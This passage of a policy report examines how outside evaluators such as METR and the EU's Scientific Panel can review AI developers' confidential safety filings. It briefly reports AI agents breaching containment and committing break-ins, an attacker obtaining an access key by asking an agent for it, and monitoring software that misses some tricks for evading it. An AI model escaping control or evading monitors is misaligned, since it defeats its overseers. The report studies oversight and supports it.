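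Access also depends on what employees feel free to say. In October 2026, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing information with METR, which they denied. Whether or not the allegation is true, the news may make staff at any developer more cautious with evaluators. A protective order states in writing who may give what information to whom. Employees who talk to embedded evaluators need an equally clear rule, or they may repeat only the company's official account. METR's interviews in 2025 avoided much of this problem because Anthropic had openly invited staff to volunteer.

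### Can evaluators keep secrets?

METR holds confidential material from several competing developers, as a trade lawyer might after many cases. METR (2026) describes how it protects this material. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's output. New staff go through background checks and practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. They also learn about less obvious leaks, such as a revealing calendar entry on a meeting-room display or a bet on a public prediction market.

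Under the rules, METR's staff may not use private knowledge to comment on a developer outside their published work, and they should avoid remarks such as "no lab is close to this ability" unless METR is speaking officially. This is sensible protection for the companies, but it also means that the outsiders who know most about unreleased models often can't correct a public claim they know to be wrong.

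In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, in March, a researcher put some AI agents on a personal server that anyone on the internet could reach. A flaw in the AI-written code silently turned off the login page meant to protect it. An attacker found the site, got the key for accessing AI models by asking an agent for it, and used about $600,000 worth of model time over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because it was used to heavy traffic and odd error messages, and because the developer provided the usage free, so nobody received a bill. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive material.

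The second incident came closer to companies' secrets. In May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, perhaps to get at unreleased models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent deceptive messages to staff and used AI agents to look for weaknesses. At about the same time, METR had accidentally left a way into an internal database through its public website. The database should have contained only results from non-sensitive models, but somebody had mistakenly included some from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the hole. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered how to use it.

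METR believes no sensitive information got out in either incident. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public website from its internal systems and expanded its logs. An outside security firm helped check the March incident, but the public account comes from METR, which had an interest in reassuring its partners. METR showed the account to several AI companies before publishing it and made minor wording changes.

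Carelessness caused both problems, as it did at the Trade Commission. Nobody was trying to steal the footnotes that the trade lawyers misfiled, but an evaluator that works for several AI developers is an attractive target, because a single break-in might expose more than one company's secrets. METR also has dedicated security staff and outside help, which an academic reading a filing on her own laptop would not have. Making her work on the developer's premises would reduce the risk of theft, but she would then depend on the developer's computers, as the *New York Times*'s experts did when OpenAI erased their saved work.

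### Criticisms of the arrangements

The writer SE Gyges has questioned how independent such evaluators are. METR takes no fees, but it depends on developers for access and free model usage. It would have much less to study if a developer withdrew access, and the $600,000 of stolen model time gives an idea of how much the free usage can be worth. Evaluators who expect to return to the same company next year have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

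METR's funding and published work are some evidence of its independence. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it wouldn't go broke if one developer cut it off. It also said publicly that Anthropic's February report didn't support its conclusion and that the August one understated the acceleration. But in each of its reviews of Anthropic's sabotage and automated-research reports, METR agreed that the risk was low, even when it thought the argument was weak. That may be because the models weren't dangerous. To know how independent METR is, we would need to see it reject a conclusion that mattered commercially to Anthropic and be allowed back afterwards.

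The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the limited scope of OpenAI's agreements. Scope matters most when an evaluator finds nothing. If a team may examine only the monitoring system and reports no serious problem, the public learns nothing about the security of the company's models, though a headline might suggest otherwise. OpenAI describes these agreements as a first phase, so it may widen them. Narrow access has worked before, in two tightly defined three-week tests of monitoring systems that both found weaknesses. A fixed scope also lets a company prepare the right files and staff in advance. But evaluators should be able to tell readers what they asked to examine and couldn't.

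The think tank Brookings has criticised access without evidence, and *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a similar objection. Ajeya Cotra works at METR and took part in the Hugging Face investigation, but she was writing in a personal capacity. She thinks it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" safety claims, because most of developers' claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and scientists have no settled way of measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She would rather have evaluators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could make the difficult judgements themselves.

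Cotra gives several reasons. Developers learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what they publish, since sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the companies would have different incentives, because they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than employees from moving fast. And if evaluators published only verdicts, nobody could tell careful evaluators from lenient ones, so a company could hire whichever it preferred.

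The November assessment shows how hard this is in practice. To show why Anthropic's models are improving faster, METR would have had to reveal how Anthropic improves them. In September, before the assessment appeared, Cotra accepted that evaluators would have to redact some intellectual property. She gave the Hugging Face report as an example of how close they could get, arguing that its readers could interpret the events about as well as she could. That investigation concerned what AI agents had done during an incident, which METR could describe without explaining how OpenAI trains its models.

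Cotra wants developers to copy each other's safety methods, while Anthropic doesn't want others to copy its ways of building better models. These aims are compatible when the evidence concerns monitoring or test results for a released model, but they conflict when the safety question is how fast a company is moving. In that case, the public may have to choose between relying on a few trusted readers and learning very little. More than one team of readers would help. The two reviews of Medtronic's data let surgeons see which findings depended on the reviewers' choices. A second evaluator with access to the same redacted evidence could show which findings about Anthropic depend on the evaluator's choices, without publishing any of that evidence.

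## Applying these mechanisms to frontier AI notices

METR has read confidential safety reports only at companies that agreed to give it access. In the EU, a group of outside experts can ask the European Commission to demand documents from an AI developer, and the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. No US law yet gives outside experts a similar way to seek documents.

### The EU's Scientific Panel

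According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the EU appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts on June 1, 2026, to serve for two years. The panel advises the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its advice covers questions such as how to test a model and whether it poses a systemic risk. Most of the experts work in academia, according to the Commission, and they serve as individuals rather than representing their employers.

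*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets most of the panel's rules. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU countries or a few closely associated ones. That leaves 12 places for people from other countries, although most leading developers are American. The Commission has filled 11 of these places, two of them with Americans.

Members sign declarations of confidentiality and of commitment to the public interest, and declare their interests. The European Commission publishes all of these declarations. The form in the Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) covers jobs, consultancy and research funding from the past five years, current shareholdings above €10,000, and the interests of partners, parents and children. If officials find a conflict, they can reject the applicant or exclude her from particular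 meetings, drafting work or votes.

Members also owe a wider duty of secrecy under Article 78 of the Act. According to *Article 78*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, this duty binds everyone involved in applying the Act. It protects trade secrets, including source code, as well as public and national security. Officials may request only data they strictly need, must store it securely and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deleting data leaves less to steal, but it could also leave nothing to check if a model causes harm two years later.

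A member who reveals secrets can lose her place on the panel. The 2025 regulation itself provides for no fine or prison sentence, so its formal penalties are weaker than those the FDA's chemist faces under the Trade Secrets Act.

#### Asking for a document

Suppose a panel member is advising the AI Office on how to classify a model. She is the rapporteur, the member who leads the task, and the Commission can appoint two other members to help her. She suspects that the developer's report misdescribes one of its tests, and she wants the test records.

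At least 20 members, a third of the panel, must authorise an expert's request. She then has to show the AI Office that she can't do the task without the records and that she is asking for no more than she needs. The Office can ask her for more information, and its two weeks to answer start only when the request is complete. It weighs the request against the developer's trade secrets and can refuse if it gives reasons. Even if the Office agrees, Article 91 of the AI Act provides only that the European Commission "may" send the developer a request for information.

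If the records arrive, only the rapporteur and her two helpers may read them, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first declare that she will use them for nothing else and describe how she will keep them safe. The Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

These rules protect secrets well, but the panel has to prove that it needs documents none of its members has read, a difficulty that worried Public Knowledge in the FCC case. The procedure also covers only new requests to developers. It doesn't explain how a member could see a notice already in the AI Office's files, though the Office could presumably show it to a rapporteur.

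#### Raising an alarm

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's definition of systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the panel to set out the facts and its reasons. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the Commission pays them only for work the AI Office has requested.

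An alert needs a simple majority, or 31 members. If it rests on documents obtained through the request procedure, at most three of those 31 will have read them, and the others will have to trust their colleagues' account. The AI Office then has two weeks to act on the alert or close it. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses a document request but not when it closes an alert. An alert that the Office accepts can lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties to assess risks and report incidents (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

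The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where that would disclose trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's "strategic interests". This rule makes it hard for a developer to suppress a general warning, but the evidence for the warning could stay secret.

#### Testing the model

Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself after consulting a board of representatives from EU governments. It can do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert, or to check whether a developer is complying with the Act when documents haven't settled the matter. The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to run the evaluation.

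The detailed rules took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the computers that run it. It can ask for everything the developer's own employees can use, which is close to what Anthropic gave METR by invitation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the evaluators' work, which would stop the developer from learning what they tested and preparing the next model for the same questions.

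The 2026 regulation also includes something like a protective order, but it is for a developer facing a fine. The developer can name outside lawyers and technical experts, who may read the Commission's complete file except internal documents and, in exceptional cases, other especially sensitive documents. For three years after the investigation ends, they must tell the Commission if they go to work for the developer or another company in the same markets. Like the data rooms in merger cases, this arrangement gives outside critics no access.

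### The panel's first six months

On October 9, 2026, the Commission called a special meeting of the panel. Members discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, whether models were becoming harder to monitor, and self-improving AI. The meeting followed the summer's break-ins by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act generally exempts testing of models not yet on the market.

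Panel members then contributed questions to the information requests the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission wants information about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

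This gave the panel influence over what the companies must answer. The Commission hasn't announced whether any members will read the answers.

No formal document request or qualified alert from the panel was publicly known by early December 2026. The Commission's account of the panel's November 23 meeting mentions neither. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), about a November 18 meeting where the panel's chair spoke, doesn't mention them either. The AI Office reports document requests to the board but doesn't have to announce them. The panel may not have needed its formal powers, since the Office was already questioning the companies. In November, the panel was still deciding what work to do on subjects such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

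#### Members from evaluators

Some of the panel's members work for evaluators that have access agreements with AI developers. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk has done research at METR. Both organisations now have agreements to work inside OpenAI, and METR also works inside Anthropic.

The 2025 regulation doesn't automatically exclude people in this position. It bars members from being employed by an AI provider, or from having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The call for applicants omitted the condition about independence, so read literally it would have excluded anyone with a contract with a provider, including people with a ChatGPT account. METR researchers are employed by METR, which makes the agreements with developers. But applicants have to state on the declaration form whether their organisation has received support, including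 non-monetary support, from a body with an interest in the panel's work. This seems to cover METR's free use of developers' models.

The Commission has to consider conflicts of interest again when it assigns a task. Keeping a METR researcher away from a file about Anthropic may not be enough, because METR has also reviewed Google, Meta and OpenAI. Officials might have to exclude her from most of the files that matter.

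Stricter rules apply to experts who test models under Article 92. The Commission must consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, and any shared staff or resources. The developer can object to a particular expert. A past contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission could still choose one with recent ties to the developer if it thought nobody else could do the work.

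Such a member also owes confidentiality to both the company and the AI Office. If a notice contradicted something she had seen at the company through her usual job, she might not be free to tell the AI Office why she doubted it, but she would at least know which document to ask for.

### What US law lets outsiders see

California's SB 53 mainly gives outsiders documents that developers write for publication. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments that includes how far outside evaluators took part. They can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if published, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. This description resembles a redaction statement, except that the company writes it about its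 own redactions.

Developers' filings to California's Office of Emergency Services stay confidential, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised yearly summary of reported incidents. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but it has no procedure for university researchers to read the filings. New York's RAISE Act similarly relies on published frameworks and reports to the state.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). The audits begin in 2028. An auditor should be able to compare a developer's public statements with its internal records, as METR did when it found that Anthropic's public report understated how fast its research was speeding up. But companies usually choose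 and pay their own auditors. If developers do the same, auditors will depend on them for fees as well as access.

"The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major congressional proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

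- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before it releases an advanced model, which would make a notice more like a drug application.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

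A federal regulator could appoint outside experts as special government employees under existing law, for up to 130 days a year. Protective orders would be legally safer if a statute authorized them, as the FCC's defeat showed, but some Commerce Department staff already know how these orders work from trade cases.

### A hypothetical 30-day review

The following case is invented, and no law now in force works exactly like it, but the durations come from real rules. A developer files a confidential notice about a new model on a Monday, day 1. The regulator can object until the end of day 30, a Tuesday, which gives it 22 working days. After that, the developer can release the model.

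The notice describes software that monitors the model for hidden attempts to get around its instructions. The developer reports that the software caught 98 percent of such attempts in tests, and lists the tricks that got past it. The regulator wants an outside computer scientist to check the claim.

#### Temporary appointment

An advisory committee like the FDA's would be too slow. The FDA requires companies to submit papers containing confidential information 42 working days before the meeting, nearly twice the length of the review of a frontier AI notice. The regulator therefore consults the scientist individually.

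If it hasn't appointed her in advance, the month may end before the paperwork is done. The FDA normally publishes a conflict waiver at least 15 days before a committee meets, so under a similar rule, a waiver published on day 8 would let her start on day 23.

Suppose instead that she already belongs to a standing panel. She updates her declaration of interests on day 1 and starts reading on day 2. By day 5 she suspects that the 98 percent depends on which tricks the developer chose to count, and she wants the raw test records. Under the EU's procedure, she might collect the 20 signatures by day 8, and the AI Office could take until day 22 to answer. If the Commission then gave the developer a week to supply the records, they would arrive on day 29.

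#### Protective order

A protective order requires a proceeding with parties, so suppose the law lets a consumer group take part and the scientist works for the group's lawyer. The regulator announces the notice on day 1. Under the timetable that lets the Trade Commission finish its first phase in 45 days, the lawyer and the scientist must apply by day 8, and the regulator approves them by day 11. The developer then has two days to send the file, but day 13 is a Saturday, so the file arrives on day 15.

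If the regulator wants her comments by day 26, she has ten working days to read it and write them, which leaves officials two working days to consider them. The developer could ask to withhold the list of tricks altogether by arguing that there is a compelling need to keep it secret.

Other existing timetables would miss the deadline. The NRC allows ten days to request documents, ten for its staff to decide and about 20 to prepare them, so she would start reading around day 40. If the developer could object to her personally, as parties can in the Northern District of California, that step alone could take 14 days.

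#### Clean team

Here the scientist joins a small team that the developer has agreed to admit. If everyone signed the contract before the notice arrived, she can start on day 1, with access to the test records and the model. METR's review of four companies in early 2026 took 29 days of access, so a team working at that pace would finish testing on day 29 and have almost no time to write up the results. A narrower task, such as checking one monitoring system, took METR about three weeks.

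Someone then has to remove the secrets from the team's conclusions before the regulator sees the conclusions. In a merger, the receiving company's lawyers do this. For AI notices, the regulator should probably choose the person, since the developer's own lawyers could also remove material that embarrasses the developer. Ten working days after the review ends, on day 44, the team has to return or destroy its files.

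Without a signed contract, the developer has little reason to hurry, because it can release the model if the regulator has not responded by day 30.

| | Temporary appointment | Protective order | Clean team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading starts | Day 2, if she is already appointed | Day 15 | Day 1, if the contract is already signed |
| What she sees | The full notice, and test records if officials get them in time | The notice, minus anything the regulator lets the developer withhold | The notice, test records and the model, unless the developer holds something back |
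| Who else sees it | The regulator's staff | Approved lawyers and experts for every party, including any rival that has joined | The rest of the team; the regulator sees only the conclusions |
| Likeliest leak | What she remembers in a later job | A secret left in the public version of a comment | What members remember, or a break-in at the team's computers |
| What the public learns by day 30 | The decision, and whatever the regulator chooses to add | Her argument, with the confidential figures removed | What the contract allows |

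The protective order benefits the public most, because the scientist's criticism reaches the public even if the regulator would rather ignore her. The clean team gives her the best evidence but the least secure access, since the developer can limit it at any time. Under all three mechanisms, she can do useful work within the month only if the names, terms and security arrangements are settled before day 1.

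A regulator could also borrow the EU's rule that the review period doesn't start until a request is complete. If the 30 days began only when the developer had supplied its test records, supplying them late would lengthen the developer's wait instead of shortening the reviewer's time.

### Difficulties special to AI

#### Secrets that help attackers

A pipe maker's costs interest only its competitors and customers. The list of tricks in the example would interest rivals and anyone who wanted to misuse the model. Arrangements that work by keeping competitors out, such as the EPA's rules on pesticide studies and Morten's walled garden, therefore give less protection for such a list. Neither would identify a criminal, or an honest academic whose laptop is poorly secured.

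A careless mistake might also harm people with no connection to the developer. Most of the Trade Commission's recent breaches involved secrets that someone left in a filed document. If someone left the list of tricks in a filing, the developer might have to repair its monitoring before anyone could use the model safely.

A regulator could keep such details in a confidential annex, as California's voting machine reviewers did, and release it after the developer has fixed the weakness, as software security researchers often do. This wouldn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because people who already have a copy can keep using the flawed version. Some test questions would also have to stay secret for longer. Once they are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, which might then do well on the test without being safer.

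#### Few experts without ties

The people who can judge a frontier model have usually worked for a developer, taken its research money or tested its models under contract. Two of the Scientific Panel's members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. The EU's rule allows this because it mainly covers current ties. The Northern District of California's template would bar both from reading the most sensitive files in a lawsuit between OpenAI and another AI developer, unless the parties agreed otherwise.

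A strict conflict-of-interest rule would protect the developer from reviewers who used to work for its competitors, and the public from reviewers friendly to the developer. But it would also leave the regulator with people who had never seen how a developer tests a model. In 2025, METR found a mistake Anthropic had made about its own training because METR knew which claim to ask about.

Appointing people with ties to several developers might reduce favouritism, judging by the FDA voting data, but those people would also carry the most secrets from one company to another.

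#### A model that changes during the review

Unlike a drug's formula, an AI system can change while experts are reviewing it. In the example, the developer might retrain the model on day 12 in response to its own tests, or improve the monitoring software on day 20. The scientist's conclusions would then apply to a version that nobody plans to release. One way to handle this is to give a separate verdict on each version, as METR did for the Opus 4.6 report.

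The regulator could require the developer to keep an unchanged copy of the model it described in the notice and to list every later change. That would give reviewers a fixed version to test, but it could discourage the developer from repairing a fault during the review. The EU's 2026 regulation partly addresses this by allowing the Commission to reopen a closed case if the decision relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the risks from the model have changed significantly.

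#### Reading isn't enough

The notice in the example could be honest but wrong. The scientist can check the developer's arithmetic and ask questions, but she has to try tricks on the monitoring software to find out whether it misses any that the developer never thought of.

Testing a large model takes specialised computers, which usually belong to the developer. Under EU rules, a developer must not slow or restrict evaluators' access enough to hamper them, and the Commission can specify how fast the model has to respond. But the AI Office has to consult the board before testing a model, and when it is checking a developer's compliance, it also has to show that documents weren't enough. It would struggle to complete these steps and run a serious test within 30 days.

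Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives anyone outside the company a right to test a model before release. Outsiders can test a model themselves once it is published, but they might find a problem only after millions of people have started using it.

### Secrecy and publication

Besides citing the risks of helping attackers and speeding up rivals, developers can argue that confidentiality makes filings more candid. A company that has to report a near miss within 15 days, before it understands what happened, will write a more useful report if journalists can't read it immediately. California's legislature seems to have accepted this argument when it exempted the reports from the public records act.

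But a developer can claim secrecy for far more than these arguments justify. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) acknowledges that such claims make the AI Act harder to enforce, although Article 78 is meant to protect only legitimate trade secrets. Margoni and King (2026) describe trade secrecy under the Act as conditional and open to review, so a developer's claim is not final. Whether this helps depends on officials having the time and nerve to challenge such claims.

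Critics want different remedies. In November 2026, three European advocacy groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, they objected that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Better-equipped inspectors could verify these claims confidentially, but that wouldn't satisfy Cotra, who wants the evidence published.

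Publishing a notice would often harm developers less than they tend to suggest, except where it covers the speed of AI research. Once a model is on sale, anyone can try to measure how often it lies or refuses a dangerous request, so the developer's own results for those tests aren't much of a secret. Training methods and tricks that still get around the model's safeguards are more sensitive. Publishing the test results and restricting only the sensitive parts would also help outside experts, who could discuss the results freely and would need special permission only for the rest.

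US regulators could announce such a split before the first notice arrives, when they are freest to set the terms. The European Commission can challenge secrecy claims later, in cases that may end in a fine. It can require a company to justify each claim, document by document, and supply a readable public version. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.
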